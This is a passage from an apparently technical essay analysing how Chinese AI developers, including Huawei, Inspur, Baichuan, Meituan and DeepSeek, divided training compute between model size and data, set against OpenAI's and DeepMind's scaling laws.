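The training schedule in the report implies that the 207-billion-parameter model was trained on 409 billion tokens, though the report doesn't state the total. The schedule lists 130,000 updates with a batch of 2,048 sequences and another 130,000 with a batch of 1,024, and each sequence holds 1,024 tokens.

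Outside sources give about a tenth of that. VentureBeat's *Huawei trained the Chinese-language equivalent of GPT-3*, a news story from the week of the announcement, gave a total of 40 billion tokens and called the model comparatively undertrained, citing 499 billion for GPT-3. That larger figure is the size of OpenAI's data set, not the amount used in training. Ding and Xiao also write that the team stopped training after 40 billion tokens. Inspur's researchers later gave a compute figure for PanGu-α that implies 42 or 43 billion. The three figures may come from the same source, perhaps the report's own graph of loss against tokens.

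The lower figure, 40 billion tokens, is more likely to be right. Training on 409 billion tokens would have used about 5.1 × 10^23 FLOPs, some 60 per cent more than GPT-3, and a team that compared its model with GPT-3 would surely have mentioned that. The listed updates then look like a plan that the team did not complete. But the report describes the move to the smaller batch, when the team gave half the chips to other experiments, as having already happened, which does not fit, because a run of 40 billion tokens would have ended long before update 130,000.

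The model was trained on 40 billion tokens, or 0.19 tokens per parameter, about a ninth of GPT-3's ratio. The losses of the team's models were still falling when training ended, and the team wrote that the models were "still under-trained".

Ding and Xiao take the early stop as evidence that a shortage of computing power held some Chinese models back. They also cite Alibaba, which planned to train its 27-billion-parameter PLUG for 120 days and cut this to 35. For PanGu-α, the shortage was probably of machine time. At the rated speed of 256 trillion operations a second per chip, the full cluster could process 40 billion tokens in about a day and a half, including the work it repeats to save memory. No cluster reaches its rated speed, but at a fifth of that speed the job would take about a week, and the listed 409 billion tokens would take about 100 days.

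### Yuan 1.0

Inspur's paper, *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), cites OpenAI's scaling paper on its first page for the finding that a Transformer improves steadily with more parameters, data and computation. It cites OpenAI's paper again when explaining why the team kept each batch below ten million tokens. It does not mention that paper's advice on how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data.

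They devoted most of their planning to making the model run efficiently on their cluster. A model of this size does not fit on one chip, so they split the work in three ways. Groups of eight chips shared the calculations within each layer, different servers held different layers, and seven complete copies of the model processed different text. Chips that share work also have to exchange results, and they may sit idle while they wait. The team derived formulas for these losses:

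- When chips share a layer, the ratio of computing time to communication time grows in proportion to h + S/6, where h is the model's width and S is the length of each training sequence. Wide layers and long sequences keep the chips busy.
- When servers hold successive layers, the later ones wait for the earlier ones to finish. The idle time, as a fraction of useful computing time, is (p − 1)/m, where p is the number of stages in the chain and m is the number of pieces into which each batch is cut. Extra layers tend to mean more stages and more waiting.

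By Inspur's formulas, a wide, shallow model trains more efficiently. Yuan 1.0 has 76 layers with a width of 16,384, while GPT-3 has 96 layers with a width of 12,288. OpenAI's finding that a model's shape matters little supports this choice, but Wu and colleagues did not cite it for that. The final model was trained with 38 pipeline stages and 480 micro-batches, which gives a pipeline idle time of 37/480, or about 8 per cent of the time spent computing. Inspur reported that its cluster ran at 45 per cent of its theoretical peak.

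Yuan 1.0 had 245.7 billion parameters and was trained on 180 billion tokens, or 0.73 tokens per parameter (a ratio unrelated to OpenAI's exponent of 0.73). The usual estimate of 6ND gives 2.65 × 10^23 FLOPs. Inspur reported a higher figure of 4,095 petaflop/s-days (each 8.64 × 10^19 operations), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3, so Ding and Xiao list Yuan 1.0 among the Chinese models that matched or surpassed GPT-3 in compute. But Inspur counted 8ND because its chips ran part of each calculation twice to save memory, while the GPT-3 figure counts 6ND. Counted at 6ND, Yuan 1.0 used about 3,070 petaflop/s-days, somewhat less than GPT-3.

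Before the main run, Inspur trained two models of 12.9 billion parameters to choose between two designs. It used 300 billion tokens for each, as OpenAI had for GPT-3. This gave the two models 23 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio DeepMind recommended five months later. Inspur then trained the final model, which was 19 times as large, on 40 per cent less text.

### Did they follow OpenAI or copy GPT-3?

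The teams may have made these choices because they followed OpenAI's advice to put extra compute mainly into a larger model. Or they may have copied GPT-3's size for prestige and lacked the Chinese text to train such a model properly. The first explanation can be checked by applying OpenAI's and DeepMind's rules to the compute each team used and, for PanGu-α, also to the compute its team seems to have planned. The OpenAI figures extend its formula in the same way as the earlier figures for GPT-3.

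| Run | Parameters and tokens | OpenAI's formula | DeepMind's 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α, as listed | 207 billion, 409 billion | 440 billion, 190 billion | 65 billion, 1,300 billion |
| PanGu-α, as probably trained | 207 billion, 40 billion | 81 billion, 100 billion | 20 billion, 410 billion |
| Yuan 1.0 | 246 billion, 180 billion | 275 billion, 160 billion | 47 billion, 940 billion |

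The PanGu-α team seems to have copied a successful model, GPT-3, rather than followed OpenAI's formula. The formula would have given a model less than half PanGu-α's size for the compute it probably used, and twice its size for the compute planned. The planned ratio of 2.0 tokens per parameter is close to GPT-3's 1.7. The PanGu-α report does not include OpenAI's scaling paper among its 42 references, and it uses the phrase "scaling law of language models" only once, without a citation, in a closing remark about models that combine text with images and speech.

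Yuan 1.0's parameter and token counts are both within about 12 per cent of what OpenAI's formula gives for its compute. This is the best evidence that a Chinese team used the formula in 2021, but I would not put much weight on it. Inspur explained its other choices at length and would probably have mentioned this one. Its smaller models are also far from the formula, which would have given about 46 billion parameters and 84 billion tokens for their compute. Inspur may have wanted a model larger than GPT-3 and trained it until the reported compute passed GPT-3's.

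The two explanations are also hard to separate. Several OpenAI researchers worked on both the scaling laws and GPT-3, so a team that copied GPT-3's proportions indirectly followed a version of the scaling laws, even if it hadn't read them.

There is good, though indirect, evidence that prestige mattered. PCNL lists among the project's key points that PanGu-α ran entirely on Chinese hardware and software, and Ding and Xiao found that Chinese companies advertised such hardware with pride. VentureBeat quotes an earlier interview in which the computer scientist Guy Van den Broeck compared giant language models in general to a very tall skyscraper in an oil-rich country, a feat of money and engineering without a scientific advance. Chinese researchers also had a practical reason to want their own model, because GPT-3 was hard to use from outside OpenAI and weak in Chinese.

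Neither team came close to running out of Chinese text, so scarcity does not explain the low token counts. Text had been scarce before. The PanGu-α team knew of only three Chinese collections above 100 gigabytes, none large enough, so it built its own, reducing 80 terabytes of raw material to 1.1 terabytes, which PCNL puts at about 250 billion tokens. The largest model saw about a sixth of that. Inspur filtered 866 terabytes of web pages, along with books and other sources, into 5 terabytes, and noted that this was enough to train Yuan 1.0 without using any text twice. If Inspur's text yielded as many tokens per terabyte as PanGu-α's, it held roughly 1.1 trillion, enough for the 940 billion that DeepMind's rule would have required. Under the same rule, PanGu-α would have needed 410 billion tokens, more than one and a half times what its collection held, so scarcity might have affected it.

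### After DeepMind's paper

Ding and Xiao write that the race for ever larger models slowed after DeepMind published its Chinchilla result in March 2022. The timing fits, but two later Chinese models show that developers could accept DeepMind's argument about data and still build very large models.

The first was GLM-130B, a model for English and Chinese from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI. Its training began on 6 May 2022, little more than a month after DeepMind's paper appeared. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) wrote in *GLM-130B* that they wanted to process as many tokens as possible because DeepMind's study suggested that most existing models were largely under-trained. They had 96 servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips, for 60 days, and trained the model on 400 billion tokens.

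The team chose the model's size so that it would run on a single server with 320 gigabytes of chip memory, not on the basis of DeepMind's result. At two bytes per parameter, 130 billion parameters take up 260 gigabytes, which leaves some room for the working data, while a model of GPT-3's size would need 350 gigabytes. The team took the width of 12,288 from GPT-3 and chose 70 layers so that the model would divide well among its chips. It had also spent months trying to stabilize training, with more than 30 failed trials at around 100 billion parameters, so it had probably settled on the approximate size before DeepMind's paper came out.

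GLM-130B was trained on 3.1 tokens per parameter, four times Yuan 1.0's ratio but far below the roughly 20 that DeepMind's rule recommends. For the same compute, about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOPs, the rule gives 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. To reach 20 tokens per parameter without shrinking the model, the team would have needed the cluster for about a year. GLM-130B still scored well above Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which had twice as many parameters, on Chinese tests. More data may have helped, but GLM-130B also had a different training objective and saw some question-and-answer material during training, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the higher scores.

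Huawei's next large model, PanGu-Σ, appeared in March 2023 with 1.085 trillion parameters. To support using so many parameters, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PanGu-Σ*, cited OpenAI's paper, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper and a third study, on scaling laws for sparse models. They also cited the three papers as showing that large models need enough training data, and they made processing text quickly one of the project's main aims.

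Huawei could do both because PanGu-Σ is sparse. The team started with the 13-billion-parameter PanGu-α and replaced one component in each of its top eight layers with 640 experts, each initially a copy of that component. Each expert has about 210 million parameters, so the 5,120 experts account for nearly all of the model's trillion parameters. A fixed table assigns each token to one expert per layer, based on the token and the subject or language of the text, so the model uses only about 13 billion parameters for any one token.

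Huawei trained PanGu-Σ on 329 billion tokens over about 100 days, using 512 Ascend chips, a quarter as many as for PanGu-α. The training data came to 0.3 tokens per parameter counting all parameters, or about 25 counting only the activated ones. Ren and colleagues did not calculate either ratio, and DeepMind had derived its rule from dense models, so it was not clear which ratio a planner should use. The run took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOPs, roughly half as many as the largest PanGu-α, on eight times as much text. On 16 Chinese test sets, PanGu-Σ averaged 64.6, against 60.7 for ERNIE 3.0 Titan and 48.6 for the 13-billion-parameter model it was built from.

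## Baichuan and Meituan refit OpenAI's formulas

Unlike Huawei and Inspur, which fitted no scaling law of their own in 2021, two later Chinese developers took OpenAI's equations and remeasured the constants on their own models and text. Baichuan, a Beijing start-up, did this in September 2023 to predict how good its next two models would be. Meituan, best known for food delivery, went further in March 2024 by publishing instructions for measuring the constants in OpenAI's main formulas.

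### Baichuan 2's forecast

Baichuan 2 is a pair of dense models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Before training them, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Baichuan 2*, trained a range of small models on the same data. These had between 10 million and 3 billion parameters and saw up to a trillion tokens each. The team then fitted their final losses with the equation

L = a × C^b + L∞.

The formula comes from a second OpenAI scaling paper, which Tom Henighan and colleagues published in late 2020. C is the training compute. L∞ is the irreducible loss, the counterpart of E in DeepMind's third formula. The other term is the reducible loss, where a sets its size and b, a negative number, sets how fast it shrinks. If b were −0.15, ten times the compute would remove 29 per cent of the reducible loss and leave the irreducible loss unchanged. OpenAI's first paper did not include an irreducible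 loss. Its power law in compute is a straight line on logarithmic axes and would eventually reach a loss of almost zero, whereas a curve with an irreducible loss flattens out as it approaches that value.

Yang and colleagues report that the curve predicted the final losses of both models with high accuracy, but they show this only on a graph, without the fitted constants or the size of the error. The forecast was also a fairly short extrapolation. A model of 3 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens uses 1.8 × 10^22 FLOPs, and the two final runs used about six and eleven times that. By comparison, OpenAI had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models with at most a thousandth of its compute.

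Such a forecast is still useful to a company about to start a large training run. Baichuan trained on 1,024 Nvidia A800 chips, and at the speed it reports, the two runs would have taken about one and two weeks. A final loss well above the curve would have suggested a fault in the data or the settings. A company can also use the curve to estimate how much a larger budget would lower the loss and decide whether the improvement is worth the money.

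The equation cannot show how to divide the budget between parameters and tokens, because compute is its only input. Training 13 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens takes about 2.0 × 10^23 FLOPs, and so does training 41 billion parameters on 820 billion tokens. Baichuan's curve gives both plans the same loss, but DeepMind's third formula, with Epoch AI's corrected constants, gives the larger model a loss about 0.8 per cent lower. The caption to Baichuan's graph indicates that every small model was trained on the same trillion tokens. If so, compute rose only because the models grew, and the trials could not have revealed this difference. The final models were trained on 2.6 trillion tokens. By Epoch AI's constants, this mismatch would make the forecast of their loss about 1 per cent too low, which is hard to see on a graph.

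### Why Baichuan trained for so long

DeepMind's rule of 20 tokens per parameter would have given Baichuan's two models 140 billion and 260 billion tokens. Baichuan trained each on 2.6 trillion. Its account of the training includes no calculation for that number, but the company's earlier models suggest that the choice was influenced by LLaMA, the model family Meta released in February 2023.

Meta's researchers knew DeepMind's result but overtrained their small models on purpose, because they cared more about the cost of running a model than the cost of training it. They reported that the 7-billion-parameter version was still improving after a trillion tokens.

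| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 143 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 |
| Baichuan-7B | 7 billion | 1.2 trillion | 171 |
| Baichuan-13B | 13 billion | 1.4 trillion | 108 |
| Baichuan 2-7B | 7 billion | 2.6 trillion | 371 |
| Baichuan 2-13B | 13 billion | 2.6 trillion | 200 |

Baichuan wrote that its first model, Baichuan-7B, had "the same model design as LLaMA". It advertised Baichuan-13B as having 40 per cent more training data than LLaMA-13B. Baichuan 2 kept the width and depth of these first models and roughly doubled the data. Baichuan thus took its model sizes from Meta and aimed to exceed Meta's token counts. Like Meta, Yang and colleagues reported that their smaller model was still improving at the end of training, but after more tokens, 2.6 trillion. DeepMind's work therefore reached Baichuan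 at least partly through Meta, which had already decided not to follow DeepMind's main recommendation.

Baichuan plainly cared about the cost of running its models, and it offered compressed versions of Baichuan-13B that fit on a consumer graphics card, but it does not say that it overtrained its models to reduce that cost. DeepMind's third formula gives a rough estimate of the tradeoff, if Epoch AI's constants carry over to Baichuan's text. A model of 21 billion parameters trained on about 420 billion tokens would have reached the same loss as Baichuan 2-7B with half the training compute. But it would need three times as much computation for every token it read or wrote, so the saving in training would be gone after about 2 trillion tokens of use. Baichuan also gave its models away, and people who download a model pay only to run it.

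### Meituan's instructions

In *Unraveling the Mystery of Scaling Laws*, Meituan's team (Su, Tian and colleagues, 2024) added a procedure that another laboratory could follow to derive the constants for a new set-up. The paper complained that OpenAI had not disclosed how to do this. That is only partly fair, because OpenAI's paper printed the equations, its own fitted values and the derivation of the best compute split, which Meituan's team reused. The team took its motto from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had joked that god decides the scaling laws but "members of the technical staff" determine the constants.

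The procedure begins with OpenAI's power law for model size, which gives the loss at the end of a long enough run:

L(N) = (N_c/N)^α_N.

Meituan's team trained models of 1 million to 60 million parameters until the loss stopped falling, without repeating any text. Taking logarithms turns the equation relating loss to model size into a straight line, whose slope gives α_N and whose intercept gives N_c. Seven models were enough to estimate both. The models could share one set of hyperparameters, because reasonable settings changed how fast the loss fell but not where it ended. To check that there was enough text, the team compared the loss on training text with the loss on test text, since a gap would have meant that the model was memorizing.

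The next step is to predict the loss partway through training. This depends on the batch size, so the team first removed its influence by enlarging the batch until further increases made no difference. For a model of about 10 million parameters, 40 million tokens per batch was enough. Under those conditions

L = (N_c/N)^α_N + (S_c/S_min)^α_S,

where S_min is the number of updates. The first term is already known. Subtracting it and taking logarithms gives another straight line, and from that the two new constants.

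### Critical batch size

Nobody trains a large model with batches that big, so the last step converts the result to an affordable batch. A model computes each update from a sample of text, and a small sample gives a noisy estimate of the best direction. Following earlier OpenAI work from 2018, Su and colleagues show that, with the best learning rate, an update with a batch of B tokens lowers the loss by only

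1/(1 + B_noise/B)

of what a noise-free update would achieve. B_noise measures how large the noise is compared with the true direction, after allowing for the curvature of the loss. If S_min is the fewest updates that could reach a given loss and E_min the fewest tokens, a run with batch size B needs

S = S_min × (1 + B_noise/B) updates and E = E_min × (1 + B/B_noise) tokens.

The critical batch size is the value of B that minimizes S/S_min + E/E_min, which gives time and computation equal weight. This value is B_noise, at which the run needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of tokens. With a batch a quarter of that size, the run needs only 25 per cent more tokens than the minimum, but five times as many updates. With a batch four times the critical size, it needs 25 per cent more updates than the minimum and five times as many tokens. Developers often use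 the largest batch their hardware can hold, which saves time but may waste a lot of computation.

To measure the critical size, Meituan's team trained a 10-million-parameter model with several batch sizes and recorded how many updates and tokens each run took to reach each of five losses. Fitting the relation above gave a critical size for each loss, and these sizes followed the power law that OpenAI had reported:

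B_crit = B_*/L^(1/α_B).

Model size does not appear in it. With Meituan's constants for C4, a public collection of web text, the critical batch is about 0.8 million tokens at a loss of 3 and 5.8 million at a loss of 2. (DeepSeek had tied the best batch size to the compute budget two months earlier, which Su and colleagues dispute.)

Putting the three steps together gives the loss after S updates with any batch size:

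L = (N_c/N)^α_N + (S_c/S)^α_S × (1 + B_crit/B)^α_S.

The critical batch size depends on L, so L appears on both sides of the equation, and a computer solves for it by repeatedly narrowing a range. For a model with 2 billion parameters that has made 100,000 updates with batches of 500,000 tokens, the C4 constants give a first term of 2.35 and a second of 0.23, for a predicted loss of 2.58. With an enormous batch, the second term would be only 0.09. The formula assumes a well-chosen learning rate. Meituan's team found theirs by trial and error, and StepFun and Alibaba later published formulas for it.

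| Constant | Meituan, on C4 | OpenAI, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| α_N | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| α_S | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| α_B | 0.205 | 0.21 |
| N_c | 1.5 × 10^14 | 6.5 × 10^13 |
| S_c | 2,600 | 2,100 |
| B_* | 1.7 × 10^8 | 2.1 × 10^8 |

### How well the forecasts did

Meituan tested the formula on models far larger than the ones it had used to fit it. On C4, it used ten small models to predict the loss curve of a 2-billion-parameter model, and the prediction was close. In a harder test, on a private mixture of 3 trillion tokens of English, Chinese and code, it again fitted the constants on ten models, with up to 60 million parameters. It then predicted the loss of a 33-billion-parameter model, about 550 times as large as the biggest of the ten. By comparison, Baichuan's final models were only two and four times as large as its biggest trial model.

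The forecast of the 33-billion-parameter model's loss on code became accurate after 200,000 updates. Su and colleagues blame the earlier errors on the warmup and the length of the extrapolation. With batches of about 4 million tokens, 200,000 updates means 800 billion tokens, over a quarter of the data set. Until then, the forecast would be little help to a developer trying to catch a faulty run early. On a type of Chinese text that was rare in the training data, the measured losses of three models fluctuated, but they followed the predicted trend and ended near the predicted values. Su and colleagues again show these matches in graphs, without error figures.

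### Is the form universal?

Su and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's equations hold generally and that only the constants change, depending on the text, tokenization, model design and context length. Their claim about the constants is well supported. N_c was more than twice as large on C4 as in OpenAI's study, even though both used English web text, so Baichuan was right to measure its own curve.

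The claim about the equations is harder to square with DeepMind's result. Su and colleagues say that other teams disagreed with OpenAI because their constants differed, and because they fitted simple functions to losses from finite batches. But the equations also imply how model size should grow with compute. By OpenAI's derivation, which Meituan's paper repeats, the exponent is

(1/α_N) / (1/α_N + 1/α_B + 1/α_S).

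Meituan's C4 constants give an exponent of 0.67, close to OpenAI's 0.73 and well above DeepMind's 0.50. An exponent of 0.50 would require an α_N of about 0.16, twice what either team measured. Different training data cannot explain the gap, because DeepMind repeated its IsoFLOP experiment on C4, the dataset Meituan used, and again got 0.50.

Meituan's small models are the more likely explanation. Meituan left out the embeddings, as OpenAI had, and some of its models had only a million parameters, so its fit may have been distorted in the way that Pearce and Song, and Porian's team, identified later in 2024. Meituan's first equation also has no term for a minimum loss, unlike the one Baichuan used. If the true curve flattens out, a straight line fitted to it has too shallow a slope, and a low α_N makes large models look like a better use of compute than they are.

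For 10^23 FLOPs, Meituan's formula gives about 90 billion parameters and 185 billion tokens, while DeepMind's rule gives 29 billion and 577 billion. Unlike DeepMind, Meituan never trained two models with the same compute to see which plan was better. Its success with the 33-billion-parameter model doesn't show which plan is better either, because the loss changes so little around the best size that an equation can predict the loss well and still get the best size wrong. Meituan's work therefore supports using these equations to forecast the loss of a model whose size is already chosen, but it is weak evidence for using them to choose the size.

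### LongCat

Meituan's recent models, the LongCat series, are mixture-of-experts models, which the 2024 formulas do not cover. Su and colleagues had acknowledged this limit, noting that both the total and the activated parameters would affect the loss. Some of the knowledge probably stayed in the company. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Xunliang Cai and Hui Su, who are both named on the 2024 paper, among its contributors.

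Meituan's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a different use of small models. LongCat-Flash has 560 billion parameters and uses about 27 billion of them per token on average. The team searched for its learning rates and the spread of its random starting values on a narrower version of the model, with a width of 768 instead of 6,144. It then applied published rules for an eightfold increase in width, keeping the embeddings' settings and dividing the other layers' learning rates and starting variances by eight. This avoided a compute-intensive search at full size. The account of pre-training includes no forecast of the loss and no formula for dividing compute between parameters and tokens.

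In January 2026, Liu, Zhang and colleagues used scaling curves in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* to test whether extra parameters help more as experts or as n-gram embeddings, a question OpenAI had not asked. N-gram embeddings are tables that store a list of numbers for each short run of tokens they cover, and looking up a list takes almost no computation. The team trained models with 280 million, 790 million and 1.3 billion activated parameters on 300 billion tokens each, and compared the two options at equal total size.

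As the team added experts, the loss fell in a straight line when plotted against the ratio of total to activated parameters on a logarithmic axis, so each further improvement needed a larger addition than the last. At low ratios, extra parameters lowered the loss more as experts than as embeddings. At higher ratios, embeddings lowered it more, until they took up about half of all parameters. The embeddings' advantage persisted to higher ratios in wider models. With 280 million activated parameters it had disappeared by a ratio of 30, but with 1.3 billion it was still clear at 50. The team used these findings to design LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 68.5 billion parameters, more than 30 billion of them in embeddings.

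The model card for Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* gives the same two rules, to add embeddings only after experts have passed their best range and to limit the embeddings' share. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, 135 billion of them in n-gram embeddings, and activates about 48 billion per token. Shen (2026) reports in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* that it was the largest model a Chinese company had trained on domestic hardware. Meituan extrapolated the rules from trials with 1.3 billion activated parameters and 300 billion tokens to a run with 37 times as many activated parameters and more than a hundred times as many tokens.

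Meituan has not explained how it chose the number of tokens. It trained LongCat-Flash on more than 20 trillion tokens and LongCat-2.0 on more than 35 trillion, or about 740 and 730 per activated parameter. Between the two models, compute roughly tripled, while activated parameters and tokens each grew by about three quarters, the equal growth DeepMind recommended. With Meituan's own C4 constants, the same increase in compute would have led to about 2.1 times the parameters and 1.4 times the tokens. Two sparse models are too few to show that the company changed its approach, and chips or available text may have determined the parameter and token counts. LongCat-2.5, released in November 2026, kept the total at 1.6 trillion parameters. Qin Shengnan (2026), in *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型* ("Meituan releases LongCat-2.5"), describes improvements in image understanding, programming and the efficient use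 of Chinese chips.

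## DeepSeek's scaling study of January 2024

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, repeated DeepMind's IsoFLOP experiment on its own text, whereas Baichuan and Meituan measured new constants for OpenAI's equations. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the quantitative hedge fund he also controlled. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek LLM* by Xiao Bi and colleagues, appeared in January 2024, two months before Meituan's.

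The team changed DeepMind's method by tuning the learning rate and batch size to each compute budget before comparing model sizes, and by measuring a model's size by the number of operations it performs on each token instead of its number of parameters. It also suggested that OpenAI and DeepMind disagreed because their training text differed in quality, and that better text shifts the best split of compute towards larger models.

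### Tuning before measuring

An IsoFLOP experiment compares models of different sizes at one budget, and the comparison is fair only if each model gets settings that suit it. If the learning rate or batch size favours large models, the bottom of the valley moves and the developer reads off the wrong size. DeepSeek therefore began by searching for good settings at small budgets and expressing them as power laws in compute. Naveed, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models*, a survey they updated in 2024, give the results as

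batch size = 0.2920 × C^0.3271 tokens,

learning rate = 0.3118 × C^(−0.1250).

With ten times the compute, the batch size grows by a factor of 2.1 and the learning rate falls by a quarter. *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Shanghai company StepFun, gives the constant in the learning-rate formula as 0.3188, while Naveed's team and the scaling survey by Li and colleagues both give 0.3118. The higher figure is probably a misprint, and it would change the learning rate by only 2 per cent.

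Tuning has the largest effect at the smallest budgets. At 10^17 FLOPs, the lowest in the study, the formula gives a batch of about 106,000 tokens. By DeepSeek's fit, the best run at that budget uses about 710 million tokens, which allows about 6,700 updates. OpenAI's usual batch of 524,000 tokens would allow only about 1,400. When Porian's team tuned these settings at each model size, the exponent for model size fell by 0.06 to 0.07. DeepSeek had therefore dealt with one cause of OpenAI's error several months before anyone identified it.

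Porian and colleagues say DeepSeek inspired their tuning. To compare the results, they used DeepMind's law to convert compute into model size. Their batch sizes were within 60 per cent of DeepSeek's, which they call remarkable agreement, but their learning rates differed by a factor of two to three. They suggest that the two teams may have used different weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters during training.

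With the settings fixed, DeepSeek ran the IsoFLOP experiment at eight budgets with about ten splits each, according to Naveed and colleagues. That matches the survey by Li and colleagues, which lists 80 runs between 10^17 and 3 × 10^20 FLOPs. DeepSeek scored the models in bits per byte on text held back from training. This measure is the loss in bits divided by the text's length in bytes, so it doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

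The experiment used little compute compared with the training it was meant to plan. If each budget was about three times the previous one, the 80 runs took roughly 4.4 × 10^21 FLOPs in total, or 0.6 per cent of the compute for DeepSeek's largest model of that month. This excludes the search for settings, which in Porian's study took about a third more compute than one scaling experiment. DeepSeek also adopted a learning-rate schedule that, unlike the usual cosine schedule, does not require the developer to fix the length of a run in advance.

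Outsiders cannot check DeepSeek's fit the way they checked DeepMind's. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, DeepSeek released no code, model checkpoints or measured losses for the study and did not state how it fitted its curves. OpenAI and DeepMind had not released code or losses either, but DeepMind did describe its fitting procedure, which helped Epoch AI find the error in it.

### Operations per token instead of parameters

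The usual estimate of compute, C = 6ND, assumes that all the work of training goes into multiplying by parameters. Some of it goes into attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others in its context. These comparisons take time but have no parameters of their own, and their cost grows with the length of the context. The survey by Li and colleagues gives this as DeepSeek's reason for introducing a new measure, M, the number of non-embedding FLOPs per token. The compute budget is then simply

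C = M × D,

as Mohanty (2025), in *The DeepSeek Series*, explains. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) sets this way of counting beside OpenAI's and DeepMind's. For a standard Transformer with n layers, a width of d and a context of s tokens,

M = 72nd² + 12nds.

The first term is equivalent to 6N, since N is about 12nd². The second term is the cost of attention, which 6N leaves out. Dividing the second by the first gives this omitted cost as a fraction of 6N, which is s/(6d). For a context of 4,096 tokens, it is 8 per cent at a width of 8,192 but 133 per cent at a width of 512. 6N is therefore least accurate for small models, which developers measure before extrapolating to larger ones.

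Data from Li and colleagues at StepFun show the same effect at a single model size. The team built several models with 429 million parameters each but different shapes. A narrow one with eight layers needed 2.83 billion operations per token, and a wider one with 14 layers needed 3.28 billion. The 6N estimate gives 2.57 billion for both.

But M is a non-embedding count, so it also excludes the last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI had ignored the same layer, and Porian's team later found that this raised OpenAI's exponent more than any other error did. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 256, the layer takes about 77 million operations per token. DeepSeek's fit gives an M of only 140 million at the smallest budget, so the omission could be large there. DeepSeek's exponent for model size may therefore be somewhat too high.

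### What the fit recommends and what DeepSeek trained

Naveed and colleagues report the fitted formulas as

M = 0.1715 × C^0.5243 and D = 5.8316 × C^0.4757.

The exponents add up to one and the constants multiply to one because M × D must equal C. With ten times the compute, the optimal model uses 3.3 times as many operations per token and trains on 3.0 times as many tokens. This is much closer to DeepMind's equal split than to OpenAI's preference for larger models, and Besiroglu and colleagues describe it as roughly proportional growth.

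For example, at a budget of 10^20 FLOPs, C^0.5243 is about 3.06 × 10^10, which makes M about 5.25 billion. Dividing M by six gives a model size of about 875 million parameters. The second formula gives 19 billion tokens, or about 22 per parameter. The table applies the same steps to other budgets. The last two budgets are those of the 7-billion and 67-billion-parameter models that DeepSeek released. DeepSeek trained each on 2 trillion tokens, according to Mohanty.

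| Budget (FLOPs) | Parameters by the fit (M/6) | Tokens by the fit | Tokens per parameter | What DeepSeek released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 23 million | 0.7 billion | 30 | – |
| 10^20 | 875 million | 19 billion | 22 | – |
| 8.4 × 10^22 | 30 billion | 470 billion | 16 | 7 billion, on 2 trillion tokens |
| 8 × 10^23 | 97 billion | 1.4 trillion | 14 | 67 billion, on 2 trillion tokens |

The ratios are approximate because dividing M by six treats attention compute as if it came from parameters. At 10^20 FLOPs, a model with a width of 2,048 and a context of 4,096 tokens would have about 660 million parameters instead of 875 million, and the ratio would be 29. The correction is smaller for wider models.

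DeepSeek's larger model was about 30 per cent smaller than the optimum given by the fit, and was trained on almost 50 per cent more text. Under Epoch AI's corrected version of DeepMind's third formula, the predicted losses of the two plans differ by less than 0.02 per cent. The optimum was also uncertain, since it came from extending a line to about 2,700 times the largest budget in the experiment. If the exponent above that budget were exactly 0.50, the optimum would be 80 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens, roughly halfway between the original optimum and what DeepSeek built.

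The smaller model departs much further from the fit. With the same compute, DeepSeek could have trained a model four times as large on less than a quarter of the text, and by Epoch AI's constants the loss would have been about 1.2 per cent lower. However, a 7-billion-parameter model takes far less compute to run. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) added the compute used to answer users to DeepMind's formula. They concluded that a developer expecting around a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than DeepMind's rule suggests. They also trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, well beyond the 286 that DeepSeek used for its smaller model.

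DeepSeek probably based both of its model sizes more on Meta's models than on its own scaling-law fit. Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, came in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, all trained on 2 trillion tokens. Mohanty notes that DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model beat the largest of these on mathematics and programming. A company that wants such a comparison has a reason to build a model of nearly the same size, whatever size is optimal under its own scaling law. DeepSeek would still have known from the fit that this size was a reasonable use of its compute.

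### Does better text call for larger models?

DeepSeek repeated the IsoFLOP experiment on more than one collection of text and got different exponents. Porian and colleagues report that its main collection gave a result close to DeepMind's, while OpenWebText2, a public collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, gave an exponent of 0.578. DeepSeek attributed the higher figure to OpenWebText2's better quality and argued that a developer with better text should spend more of any extra compute on model size.

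This could explain the earlier dispute. OpenAI's exponent of 0.73 came from a similar selection of pages, and DeepMind's 0.50 came from a broader mixture, about half of it general web text. If careful selection raises the exponent, both laboratories could have been right about their own data.

Mohanty's intuition for the claim is that a larger model soon runs out of things to learn from text full of duplicates and spam, while more parameters can be useful when the text is dense and varied. In DeepMind's third formula, the exponent for model size is β/(α + β), where α is the exponent for parameters and β the exponent for data. Better text raises the model-size exponent by increasing β by a larger factor than α, so the developer needs fewer extra tokens as the budget grows than it otherwise would. An exponent of 0.578 requires β to be 1.4 times α, and OpenAI's 0.73 would require it to be 2.7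 times α.

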